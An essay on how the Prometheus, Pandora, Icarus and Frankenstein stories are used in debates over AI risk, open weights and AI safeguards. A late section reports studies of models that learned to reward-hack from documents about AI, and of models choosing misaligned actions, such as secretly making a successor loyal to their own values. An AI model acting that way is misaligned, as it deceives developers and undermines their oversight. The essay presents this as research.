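# Prometheus, Icarus and Frankenstein in the debate over AI risk

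## Prometheus, Pandora and Icarus: what the ancient texts say and how AI writers use them

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow old stories of overreach, especially the Greek myths of Prometheus, Pandora and Icarus, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*. The debate is about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, up to human extinction. Critics usually call the view that AI is likely to destroy or permanently disempower humanity "AI doom". Much of the debate concerns superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task), alignment (making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend) and open weights (the trained parameters that some developers publish, so that anyone can copy and run the model and nobody can recall it).

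Some writers use these myths to warn the people building AI, and some use them to praise those people. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, cite the myths as a reason to discount fears about AI, arguing that people have always told stories about punished pride. All of them rely on popular versions of the myths, which often differ from the oldest surviving ones.

### Prometheus the trickster and Prometheus the benefactor

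The earliest full account comes from the Greek poet Hesiod, who told the story in both the *Theogony* and the *Works and Days* around 700 BC. Roberto Nickel's edited collection *Myths of the Greek and Roman Gods* (2022) includes both versions. Prometheus, whose name the Greeks took to mean forethought, is a cheat. When gods and mortals divide a slaughtered ox at Mekone, he hides the good meat inside skin and stomach, covers the bare bones in shining fat, and invites Zeus to choose. Zeus sees through the trick but takes the bones anyway, and in his anger withholds fire from mankind. Prometheus steals it back in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus then chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night. Zeus also sends mankind the first woman, and toil and disease come with her. Both versions end with the moral that nobody can outwit Zeus.

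Hesiod's account is awkward for anyone who wants fire to stand for a dangerous technology, because the fire is neither new nor harmful. Men already had it before Zeus took it away and Prometheus gave it back. Their suffering comes from the punishment that Zeus, in anger, imposes afterwards. Lee Francis, who teaches marketing at Lancaster University, writes in *AI and Myths* that AI, like fire, will burn users who handle it carelessly. This is sensible advice, but it is based on experience of fire rather than on the poem.

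The tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, traditionally attributed to Aeschylus and translated by Herbert Weir Smyth in 1922, instead casts Prometheus as humanity's defender against Zeus. Zeus has recently seized power with Prometheus's help and plans to wipe out the human race and make another. Only Prometheus opposes him. He plants "blind hopes" in mortals so that they stop foreseeing their deaths, then gives them fire, from which they will learn many arts. Later he says that people lived underground like ants and did everything without judgment until he taught them to tell the seasons by the stars, count, write, harness animals, sail ships, mix medicines and read omens. Zeus, described in the play as a "tyrant", tortures him for all this.

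The two versions support opposite morals. A reader of Hesiod could conclude that taking a power from those who guard it brings misery on people who had no part in the theft. The play could instead lead a reader to conclude that keeping such a power from people is tyranny, and that whoever shares it does right and is punished for it. Someone who wants AI companies to publish their models' weights can quote Aeschylus, and an opponent can quote Hesiod, but neither quotation is evidence about the models. The play's praise of Prometheus is also mixed. The Chorus calls the blind hopes he gave people a great benefit, but soon afterwards tells him that he has done wrong. A critic of AI optimism could cite the blind hopes too, because they work by keeping people from seeing their doom.

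Modern writers mostly present Prometheus as a benefactor and leave out his trickery. Michael Falk (2025), in *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries*, identifies his gift in the play as intelligence, because humans before it saw without seeing and heard without hearing. Falk suggests that perhaps investors believe in AI because the myth lies deep in their imaginations. He may be right, but the source of their belief has no bearing on what AI can do.

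In his autumn 2026 essay *The Hills Are Alive (with the Sound of Screaming)*, Joey Connolly writes that each of the "agents of technocapital" imagines himself "a little postmodern Prometheus", "But Prometheus was punished." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accepted the comparison. Connolly's retort works only with Hesiod's version of the myth, because in *Prometheus Bound* the punishment discredits Zeus. Even in Hesiod's version, the punishment happens because Zeus inflicts it. If AI goes badly wrong, the harm will have to come about through some physical or social process, and the myth doesn't help a reader work out which one.

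### Pandora, whom the gods manufactured

In the *Theogony*, the woman Zeus sends has no name and no jar. She is herself the harm, and all women descend from her. Hesiod compares them to drones living off the work of the hive. Retellings for readers interested in technology tend to drop this part, though it takes up a good share of the poem's account.

In the famous version, in the *Works and Days*, Zeus divides the work of making her among the gods. Hephaestus, the smith, mixes earth with water and moulds her in the shape of a girl. Athena is to teach her weaving, and Aphrodite is to give her allure. Hermes gives her a lying tongue, a criminal's heart and a voice, and names her Pandora, "all gifts". He delivers her to Epimetheus, the brother of Prometheus, whose name means afterthought. Prometheus had told him to accept nothing from Zeus and send everything back, but Epimetheus accepts her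 and understands only later. Pandora takes the lid off a *pithos*, a large storage jar, and sorrows and diseases fly out among mankind. Only Hope is still under the rim when she shuts the lid, as Zeus planned. The "box" is usually traced to Erasmus, who used a different word for the jar when he wrote about it in Latin in the sixteenth century.

Readers have long puzzled over why Hope stays inside. The other contents had to get out before they could hurt anyone, so it is hard to see how Hope could do any good shut in. Bruce MacLennan (1995), in the notes to his translation, reports the mythographer Timothy Gantz's suggestion that the Greek word, *elpis*, may mean expectation. The closed lid could then be a mercy, because it spares people the knowledge of what is coming, much as the blind hopes do in *Prometheus Bound*. Francis tells businesses that the myth reminds them "that hope always remains,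 if we act wisely", but he adds the condition himself. In Hesiod, nobody has acted wisely, and the lid comes down because Zeus wants it down.

Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science, applies the Pandora myth to AI in *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in 2018. She emphasizes that Pandora was "made, not born" and calls her a "lifelike android". Zeus commissioned her, Hephaestus built her to a specification, and her only mission was to enter a household and open the jar. Mayor draws her lesson from the brothers Prometheus and Epimetheus. "Prometheans" look ahead, and she counts among them Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the technology leaders who warned about AI weapons in a 2017 letter that said, "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." "Epimetheans" see the short-term gain, and her examples are optimists such as Mark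 Zuckerberg. Mayor therefore uses Prometheus to represent people who urge caution, while Francis uses him to represent bold innovation and Connolly treats him as the founder's flattering picture of himself.

Hesiod certainly describes Pandora as made, and made to instructions, but it is harder to find a machine in his text. Mayor describes a Pandora who has no emotions and will never age or die. Hesiod mentions none of this, and in the *Theogony* he makes her the first of a line of mortal women. He also seems to give her a mind. In the translation in *Myths of the Greek and Roman Gods* she opens the jar "driven by her own thoughts", and MacLennan cites Gantz for the view that Hesiod's verb implies she understood the consequences beforehand. Mayor is more careful in her book *Gods and Robots*, where she finds it "unclear" whether Pandora can learn, choose or act autonomously, in a passage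 quoted in The Next Web's *What Greek myths can teach us about the dangers of AI* (2023).

Even if Mayor is right about the android, Pandora fits only some kinds of AI risk, because she does exactly what Zeus wants. AI researchers would call her aligned with him. The danger comes from his intentions and Epimetheus's credulity, so she is a fair comparison for an instrument of fraud or a weapon, and weapons were the subject of the 2017 letter. But people who work on alignment worry about systems that turn out to be harmful although their makers meant them to be harmless, and Pandora is a poor comparison for those.

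Prometheus's warning to Epimetheus is also narrower than it looks in modern versions, because it was about accepting gifts from Zeus. The Next Web likens the jar to a neural network whose inner workings nobody can read, and draws the moral that people should think before acting. That advice is too general to help a government decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

Jacqueline Arthur-Montagne (2026), in *Slaves and Other "Artificial Intelligences"*, also quotes Mayor on ancient automata, but argues that the history of Roman slavery is more instructive. Herodes Atticus, a senator whose son could not learn the alphabet, raised 24 slave boys alongside him and named each after a letter. Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man in Seneca's letters, owned slaves who had memorised the Greek poets. They fed him verses at dinner parties, and he claimed to know whatever anyone in his household knew.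 Arthur-Montagne argues that intelligence without effort has depended on other people's hidden labour, and may do so again. Her argument concerns the present harms of AI more than any catastrophe, but because Roman slavery existed, readers can compare it with the working conditions behind today's AI and judge how similar they are.

### The irreversibility argument without the jar

Most writers use Pandora's story as an image of something that gets out and cannot be put back. Francis writes that AI, "once deployed, is hard to recall", though this depends on how a company deploys it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for everybody. If it publishes open weights, other people can keep copies on machines it does not control, and if it later discovers a flaw, it can correct only its own copy.

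The argument for caution can start from that fact, without the Greek myths. A developer does not know whether a model is safe to publish, but would learn more by testing it. If the developer could undo publication, it might as well publish, watch what happens and act on what it learns. If it cannot, publishing now means losing the chance to act on what it would have learned later. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

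An invented example shows how much depends on the word "cannot". Releasing a model gains 10 if it is safe, with probability 0.9, and loses 100 if it is dangerous, with probability 0.1. Releasing now is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Waiting loses 1 in either case but reveals whether the model is safe, and the developer then releases it only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If the developer could recall a dangerous model and limit the total loss to 5, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is better than waiting.

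| Choice | Model is safe (0.9) | Model is dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, no recall | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Release now, recall possible | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

Every row has the same odds of danger and the same benefit from a safe model. The rows differ only in whether recall is possible, and that changes the best choice, so the argument depends on irreversibility.

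Waiting is better than releasing now whenever *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* is the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *c* is the loss from waiting. The benefit of a safe model does not affect this comparison because the developer gets it either way, so doubling that benefit weakens the case for waiting only if it also increases *c*. With these figures, the two choices are equally good when *L* is 10, so waiting is better when *L* is 100 and releasing now is better when *L* is 5.

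The example also makes assumptions that a defender of open weights would dispute. It assumes that waiting reveals something, but if nobody tests the model during the delay, the developer loses 1 and learns nothing. It also assumes that the loss from waiting, *c*, is small. If the model would speed up medical research, *c* may be large, and once it passes 10 in this example, even the reckless release does better than waiting. The delay also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. People who disagree about open weights disagree about these quantities, and nothing in Hesiod helps to estimate them.

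### Icarus, hubris and nemesis

The best-known version of the Icarus story is in the eighth book of the *Metamorphoses*, by the Roman poet Ovid, from the early first century AD. The craftsman Daedalus is stuck on Crete, where King Minos controls the land and the sea, so he builds wings of feathers, thread and wax for himself and his son Icarus. He tells the boy to keep to a middle course, because the water will weigh down the feathers if he flies too low and the sun will burn them if he flies too high. Icarus begins to enjoy himself, leaves his father's course and climbs. The wax softens and he falls into the sea. Daedalus finds feathers on the waves, curses his own skill and buries his son.

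Modern writers who use the Icarus story usually repeat Daedalus's warning about flying too close to the sun and leave out his warning about flying too close to the sea. The second warning matters in an argument about technology because it implies that too much caution is also dangerous. Anyone who cites Ovid against an AI company should explain what flying too low would be and how to tell where the safe range lies.

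Francis also gives Icarus "self-made wax wings". In Ovid, his father Daedalus made them, which shifts the blame. Daedalus, the maker, knows the wings' limits, warns his son about them, and survives, while Icarus, the user, dies. If AI companies belong anywhere in the story, they are closer to Daedalus, whose mistake, if he made one, was to give a boy equipment with a narrow margin of safety and rely on a warning to keep him within it.

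The fault of Icarus is usually called hubris, which in modern English means pride that oversteps human limits. The Next Web presents roughly that as the Greek meaning, describing hubris as an act that disregards limits set by the gods, who then punish it. Aristotle, discussing anger in the second book of the *Rhetoric*, instead defines hubris as doing or saying things that shame the victim, purely for the pleasure of feeling superior. He counts retaliation for an injury as revenge, not hubris. Athenian law treated hubris as an offence against a person, and any citizen could prosecute it.

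By this definition Icarus is innocent, since he humiliates nobody. The Greek word could also extend to presumption, though. Hesiod calls Menoetius, another brother of Prometheus, a man of hubris ("outrageous", in Hugh Evelyn-White's translation), and has Zeus strike him down for "mad presumption and exceeding pride". He does not apply the word to Prometheus. The standfirst of Leah Libresco Sargeant's *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid* (2026) is closer to Aristotle than most talk of hubris is: "Techies want AI so it can humiliate us." But there the machine would do the humiliating, whereas Aristotle's offender does it himself, for fun.

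The word "nemesis" has also changed meaning and now refers to the retribution that follows wrongdoing or excess. In Hesiod, Nemesis is a goddess, a daughter of Night. Aristotle uses a related verb, again in the second book of the *Rhetoric*, for the pain of seeing someone prosper undeservedly. All of these senses require someone who resents the offence. Without gods to resent it, "nemesis" is a solemn word for consequences, and a writer who predicts it still has to explain how they come about.

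In Ovid, Icarus falls because the sun's heat softens the wax holding his feathers together. Pride may explain why he flew so high, but a humble boy at the same height would have fallen too. Critics who accuse an AI company of hubris make a useful point to the extent that they identify what could fail, as the wax did.

Francis writes that some companies, racing to build more powerful AI, have ignored "technical, ethical, and societal" limits, and that false outputs and deaths have followed. He does not specify the limits. False outputs are a weak example of harm from pride, because a modest company's model can produce them too. His practical advice, that companies should not automate a process before they understand it, is better than his diagnosis. It identifies a way of failing, and a company could act on it without settling whether it was proud.

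George Zarkadakis, an AI engineer and writer whom The Next Web interviewed, finds a lot of hubris in AI because people who no longer need God "think we are gods" and are building gods of their own. This is a judgment of the builders' character, and it could be true even if their machines worked perfectly. The article's explanation of how AI could be dangerous is separate. Zarkadakis adds that a fully autonomous machine could think in any way and so could be dangerous, and the article quotes Hawking's warning that an AI might redesign itself at an ever increasing rate while humans, limited to the pace of biological evolution, fell behind. The talk of gods adds nothing to Hawking's claim, which one can dispute by asking whether such redesign is possible and how fast it would go.

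The most interesting of these texts is *AI: a very human tragedy* (2026) by the literary critic Terry Eagleton, which the magazine UnHerd published in September, after King Charles III had spoken with the heads of the AI industry. UnHerd put a picture of Daedalus and Icarus at the top, with the line "Mankind will always overreach", but Eagleton begins with the economic system rather than pride. He thinks it pointless to appeal to the consciences of chief executives, because the system promotes profit over people as surely as a tiger bites. If everyone perishes together, he suggests, a plausible cause is "organized greed". His argument implies that modest executives under the same pressures would behave much as arrogant ones do, which a critic could test.

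Eagleton then turns to tragedy, in which power becomes weakness and humanity falls victim to its own achievements. Like Oedipus, he writes, people bring their fate on themselves while boasting of their intelligence. That intelligence is a large part of the trouble, because reason separates from the body and becomes an independent and perhaps hostile force. In his most concrete passage, he argues that strangling someone by hand is difficult because the body revolts, but that creatures with language can invent ways of killing from a distance that avoid this revulsion. This is also a mechanism, and it applies readily to AI weapons, but neither it nor the profit motive explains how an AI might escape the control of the people who built it. Eagleton's description of that event, with a squad of brainy robots on the garden path firing lethal rays, is plainly a joke.

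Eagleton's explanation also has different implications from UnHerd's headline. If the profit system is the cause, as he argues, other institutions could reduce the danger and it makes sense to argue about which, whereas no institution would help if mankind will always overreach, as the headline implies. Eagleton himself remarks that humanity acquired the means of its own extinction long before AI. Governments built those weapons for reasons other than profit, so greed cannot be the whole explanation.

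## Frankenstein and Isaac Asimov's reply to it

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a student makes a living being, and the deaths that follow come from what he, the creature and the people they meet do to one another. Because no god sends these troubles as a punishment, as the angry Zeus does in Hesiod, readers can argue about their cause. Some blame the student for making the creature, some for abandoning it, and some for building something he could neither predict nor control.

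### The story Victor tells

Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter and tells nobody. For nearly two years he works in a "solitary chamber, or rather cell" at the top of the house and stops writing to his family. He first plans a being of ordinary size, but makes it about eight feet tall because the small parts slow him down. When it opens its eyes one night in November, its looks disgust him and he runs from the room. It comes to his bed and stretches out a hand, and he runs again. The next day he finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He does not search for the creature or warn anyone that it is loose.

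The creature learns to speak and read by watching a poor family through a chink in a wall, and he secretly brings them firewood. When he shows himself, they drive him off. He pulls a drowning girl from a river, and her companion shoots him. He then murders Victor's young brother William and plants a portrait on a servant, Justine, who is hanged for the crime. On a glacier near Chamonix he tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He asks for a mate and promises to live with her in the wilds of South America. Victor consents and starts work in Orkney, but he comes to fear that the pair will have children and that "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", so he tears the unfinished body to pieces. The creature retaliates by killing Victor's friend Clerval and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth.

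Victor pursues the creature into the Arctic, where he meets Robert Walton, an explorer bound for the Pole, and tells him the story as a warning of "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". He refuses to reveal his method. But his advice is inconsistent. When Walton's sailors want to turn back from the ice, Victor urges them to "be men, or be more than men". As he is dying, he tells Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, and then adds that "yet another may succeed". He says of his own past conduct, "nor do I find it blameable". Walton turns south only because his crew insist, and he resents it. The crew may offer a better lesson in restraint than Victor does, since their lives were at stake and they had a say in the decision.

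The 1818 edition was anonymous, but the later edition, as James notes in *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831*, carries Shelley's name and a new introduction. In this *Author's Introduction* (1831), she describes the waking dream from which the book came and calls any human attempt to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator" supremely frightful. The 1818 preface, which she attributes to her husband, contains no such judgement and warns readers against drawing any philosophical doctrine from the book. The introduction also gives the student in her dream a motive, besides fright, for abandoning the thing he made. He hopes that, "left to itself", it will die.

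### Making the creature, leaving it and losing control of it

If Frankenstein's wrong was to make the creature, an AI developer should learn restraint. Shelley's 1831 introduction supports this reading more than the plot does. By his own account, the creature does no serious harm for about a year, and he might have continued that way if anyone had tolerated him. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that making him was enough to doom everybody.

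Victor also gives Walton a more exact rule than "do not create". He says that any study that weakens a person's affections is "unlawful", and that if people had kept to this rule, America "would have been discovered more gradually" and the empires of Mexico and Peru would have survived. He is complaining about haste and isolation as much as about ambition. Nobody could object to his own project because nobody knew about it. A laboratory that followed his rule would work slowly enough, and with enough other people, for somebody to object.

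The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Love Your Monsters* (2012) that Victor Frankenstein's crime was that "he abandoned the creature to itself", not that he was proud. Latour thought people repeat this crime when they fail to care for their technologies as they would for their children. He was writing about environmental politics, against greens who wanted humanity to repent and withdraw from nature. He defended the precautionary principle as a duty to follow unexpected consequences "through all the way", not a duty to abstain. An AI company that accepted this duty would monitor a model after release, repair it, and pay for the damage it caused.

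Latour's main evidence is the creature's speech on the glacier, and three years later Latour (2015) repeated that the creature became wicked because his maker abandoned him. But the speaker is a murderer pleading his case, and Victor wonders whether his promises are "a feint". The firewood he gathered and the rescue he made support his account, yet Victor knows of them only because the creature tells him. Anyone who judges an AI system by its own statements has the same difficulty. Even if the creature's account is entirely true, the family, the villagers and the man with the gun also rejected him, so a devoted maker might not have been enough to keep him from becoming wicked.

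A critic in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, objects that Latour separates Victor's pride from his failure to care for the creature. The critic argues that pride made ordinary parental care impossible, because Victor wanted glory and so saw the material for a miracle, not a person who would need him. The novel supports this reading. Before the creature is alive, Victor looks forward to more gratitude than any father could claim, and he doesn't consider what a creator owes his creature until they meet on the glacier, after William's death. The objection matters for AI because a company may promise to look after its models but build them for reasons, such as beating a rival to the next release, that leave no time for it.

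A creator can also stay with a creation without caring for it. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Clive Hamilton rewrites the plot so that Victor's chemistry professor makes the monster and glories in it instead of fleeing. It is also hard for outsiders to judge which creators are acting responsibly. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* likens Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars to Victor's flight, while The Conversation's *What can be done about our modern-day Frankensteins?* presents OpenAI, which it describes as Musk's initiative for safer AI, as closer to what Latour had in mind. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company.

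A third group of readers focuses more on Victor's lack of control than on his motives. Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, calls the monster the first modern superintelligence, because he goes from knowing nothing to literacy and cunning within months and Victor cannot thwart him. Victor even misreads "I shall be with you on your wedding-night" as a threat to himself and leaves Elizabeth alone. His early choices made the creature harder to control. He considered starting with a being of "simpler organization" but was too excited by his success to do so. He also chose the giant frame merely to save time, and it later lets the creature outrun and overpower him. Still, Victor never tries to control the creature at the start, so the novel is poor evidence that control is impossible. It better shows what a maker risks by not thinking about control.

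In Orkney, Frankenstein asks for the first time what he is about to make. He knows nothing of the female's dispositions. She might be far worse than her mate, and she might refuse "to comply with a compact made before her creation", because only her mate had promised to leave Europe. A developer who reasoned like this would want proof of control before building a system, and would not assume that a model will behave well because its predecessor did. Taken strictly, this demand would forbid everything new, since nobody can prove much about a being that does not exist. Trying the simpler organism first would have been a workable compromise.

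The critic in The New Atlantis finds Victor as grandiose in this refusal as he was before, because he puts the human species ahead of the lonely person in front of him. Whether that is fair depends on how likely it was that the creatures would produce a race of devils. On his deathbed, Victor defends himself by saying that his duties to humanity involved "a greater proportion of happiness or misery". The principle is reasonable, but he never estimates the danger. The creature kills Clerval and Elizabeth because Victor refuses, whereas nobody would have been killed if he had refused to make the first creature.

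### Del Toro's film, stupid machines and the limits of the comparison

Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein* (2025) brought the comparison back into the news. Del Toro told NPR that October that he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", though he worried less about artificial intelligence than about natural stupidity. His Victor stays with the creature at first. He chains it in the cellar and tries to teach it, then loses patience and sets fire to the building. Latour's advice to stay with the creature looks incomplete here, because this Victor stays and is cruel. An arms dealer also pays for the laboratory, which puts Victor under some of the commercial pressure that Shelley's student never felt.

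Falk also writes about stupidity. He argues that the fearful fascination with superintelligent machines, which he calls "Frankenstein Syndrome", distracts the public from stupid machines already in use. Following Kant, he distinguishes lacking concepts from lacking judgement about when to apply them. His example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program from 2014 that correctly identified over 93% of the unfamiliar pictures in a test. It could sort pictures into 1,000 categories but could not detect when a picture belonged to none of them, and in those cases it gave an absurd answer with full confidence. Falk points out that related programs identify people in airports.

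Falk's complaint about harm is sound, but he has little evidence that worry about superintelligence distracts people from it. He measures how much superintelligence occupies the public partly by the earnings of Marvel films, and box-office figures cannot show that a regulator neglected a faulty face-recognition system. GoogLeNet, which labels pictures, is also a poor guide to current AI agents, which write and run code. His best literary example works against him. In Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, the iron man Talus serves a knight of justice and does nothing but thrash wrongdoers. He obeys perfectly, yet he would level a city if a human did not restrain him. Falk describes Talus as optimising a single objective, and people who fear superintelligence worry about much the same machine with nobody strong enough to restrain it.

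The novel fits AI badly in two other respects. First, Victor works alone, so the project ends when he destroys the second body and sinks the pieces in the sea. If an AI company stops, its competitors may carry on. Second, there is only one creature. The creature plans to burn himself so that his remains will teach nobody to make another, and Victor dies without revealing the secret, whereas software leaves copies. The race of devils Victor fears would have needed generations to multiply, but an operator with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

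Copying also has advantages, because a developer can put the same model through thousands of trials before release and can go back to an earlier version. Victor had only one body and could not test it first. Neglect makes the creature dangerous by making him miserable and resentful, but a neglected AI system can do harm without resentment, simply because nobody has corrected its faults.

### Asimov's safeguards

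Isaac Asimov thought that engineers would not behave like Victor. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *I, Robot*, stories in which robots destroy their creators bored him, and he began writing a different kind at nineteen. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he explained that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and electric wires have insulation, and he expected people to build safeguards into robots too. Eando Binder's Adam Link stories had already portrayed a decent robot and, according to Robohub's *The Original I, Robot Had a Frankenstein Complex*, asked what form of control over robots is appropriate, a question Asimov did not foresee.

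Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he worked out, as the fan-written wiki TV Tropes records, with help from the editor John W. Campbell:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

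"Runaround" (1942) is about a conflict between obedience and self-protection. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan tells the robot Speedy to fetch some from a pool but does not stress the order. Something near the pool would damage Speedy, and because he was expensive to build, his makers have strengthened his Third Law. At a certain distance from the pool, the impulse to obey and the impulse to protect himself cancel out. He retreats when he gets closer than that and comes back when he gets farther away, so he runs in circles round the pool, babbling like a drunk.

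A simple formula, which is not Asimov's, shows why Speedy circles the pool at a particular distance. Suppose the order pulls him in with a constant strength *o*, and the danger pushes him away with strength *d*/*r*, which weakens as his distance *r* from the pool grows. The two are equal when *r* = *d*/*o*. If *d* is 100 and *o* is 10, he circles at a distance of 10. A casual order (small *o*) and a strengthened Third Law (large *d*) both widen the circle, while an emphatic order with *o* at 100 would bring him to a distance of 1.

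Powell first tries to drive the robot back by using chemicals to increase the danger, but this only moves the circle Speedy is running in. Powell then walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law overrides everything else. Speedy rescues him, then fetches the selenium when given a firmly worded order. The First Law did not make Speedy enter the pool from the start because he did not know that both men would die without the selenium.

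Asimov answers the revolt plot with this story, in which no robot hates anybody. The trouble comes from a careless order, a sensible decision to protect costly equipment and a danger nobody knew about. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* credits the Laws with helping to end the convention of the robot as metal monster and with generating many stories about loopholes. Asimov needed something to go wrong to have a plot, so the failures in his stories don't show how often real rules fail, but they do illustrate how individually reasonable rules can combine badly.

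The origin of the phrase "Frankenstein complex" supports people who worry about AI more than its later use suggests. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* traces it to "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding* published in March 1947. In the sentence quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*, the mathematician Bogert, reproving the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, concedes that the complex "has a certain justification" and says this is why the First Law exists. Calvin is alarmed because their company, at a customer's request, has weakened the First Law in a few robots so that they will stop interfering when people take small risks at work. One of these robots hides after a man tells it to get lost, and it attacks Calvin when she exposes it.

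Asimov's comparison with banisters therefore holds only if engineers know how to build the safeguard and nobody removes it. His robots have the Laws built into their brains, but developers of language models have no equivalent place to put a law. They train a model on an enormous amount of text, including many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and then train it further to behave well.

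### Stories about hostile AI as training data

Some researchers suspect that this text is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a model that has read mostly about treacherous AIs may act like one when a user addresses it as an AI. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a result of this kind. Models became more inclined to reward hack (game the way a task is scored) after training on invented documents that described Anthropic's Claude as prone to it. Further training like that given to commercial models removed the worst of the behaviour.

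Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text. They trained one version on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well in them for the other.

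The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or secretly to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would spread to them. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training in good behaviour.

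| Text the model read | Questions the documents covered | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about bad AIs made the model worse by six points on the situations they covered and had no effect elsewhere. Filtering out ordinary writing about AI had a larger effect, which suggests that such writing does some harm. Adding examples of good conduct had the largest effect, and the benefit survived later training in how an assistant should behave. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After the later training, the model given extra bad examples also did better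 than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, though they found lasting harm when they added the bad examples only late in training.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, so they measure which answers a model picks, not what it would do with tools and time. The models were far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs. They also left out the reinforcement learning that AI companies now use heavily. Adding the examples of good behavior lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points.

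The experiment also can't show that *Frankenstein* or any other story is to blame, because the filter removed technical and general writing about AI along with the fiction, and the synthetic documents included research papers and news reports as well as science fiction and film plots. The results give writers little reason to stop publishing warnings, since adding examples of good behavior worked much better than removing the discussion of AI. In many of those examples, the AI considered the misaligned action, as a reader of *Frankenstein* might expect, and then decided against it.

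## Sam Altman as Prometheus, and the comparison with the atomic bomb

In October 2026 an interviewer compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Prometheus. Mary Shelley had given that name to a student who kept his discovery secret, whereas Altman promises to share his. Zazoom's *Il futuro secondo Sam Altman* (2026) identifies the interviewer as Mark Guiducci, the global editorial director of Vanity Fair. Asked how he would like history to remember him, Altman said he hoped OpenAI would have made AI "something that people were given", like fire or electricity, and not something that happened to them. The interviewer said this was essentially Prometheus, and Altman answered that it was "closer to that than other things you could come up with". Yildirim (2026) reports the exchange for Gizmodo in *Sam Altman Thinks He's the Prometheus of Silicon Valley*. The headline overstates what happened,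 because Altman accepted a comparison that the interviewer had offered. He also said it would be great if the history books never mentioned him.

Altman says many people in Silicon Valley wanted only a "small priesthood" to have AI and to decide, as benevolent dictators, how everyone else would benefit. But OpenAI thought that giving people this "superpower" would do far more good than harm. Altman expects open models to bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", but he would not ban them, and he thinks society must accept "some fairly severe cyber incidents" in exchange for liberty.

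Open models fit the myth better than OpenAI's main product does, if giving means giving up control. Prometheus gives away the fire itself, and the developers of open models publish their weights, but OpenAI keeps the model behind ChatGPT on its own computers.

Altman told Politico that society should accept limited harms it can understand but never a risk of devastation, according to Huxiu's summary of the interview, *Sam Altman专访* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, adds that Altman and the rival company Anthropic still disagree about regulation. Altman wants tests and limits for only the most advanced models, and no licences for models a generation or two behind.

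But "behind" is relative. According to Zhao Ying's *Altman深度访谈*, a summary for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, Altman told Vanity Fair that a year earlier a company could reasonably release a model that might be slightly unsafe, but that models are now too capable for that. If capability makes a model dangerous, that model stays dangerous after a better one appears. A model two generations behind in 2028 may well be stronger than the ones that worried him in 2026. He could reply that defenders will have the better models by then, which helps if they can repair software faster than attackers can break into it.

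Altman also compares AI with aviation, where strict rules have not ended crashes, and thinks that politics, not companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable. In a July 2026 interview with the YouTube host Ti Morse, he claimed that every trade of liberty for safety has been a net loss in the long run. These views are hard to reconcile, because aviation rules are such a trade and airline passengers have benefited greatly from them.

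### The heroic Prometheus of Goethe, Shelley and Marx

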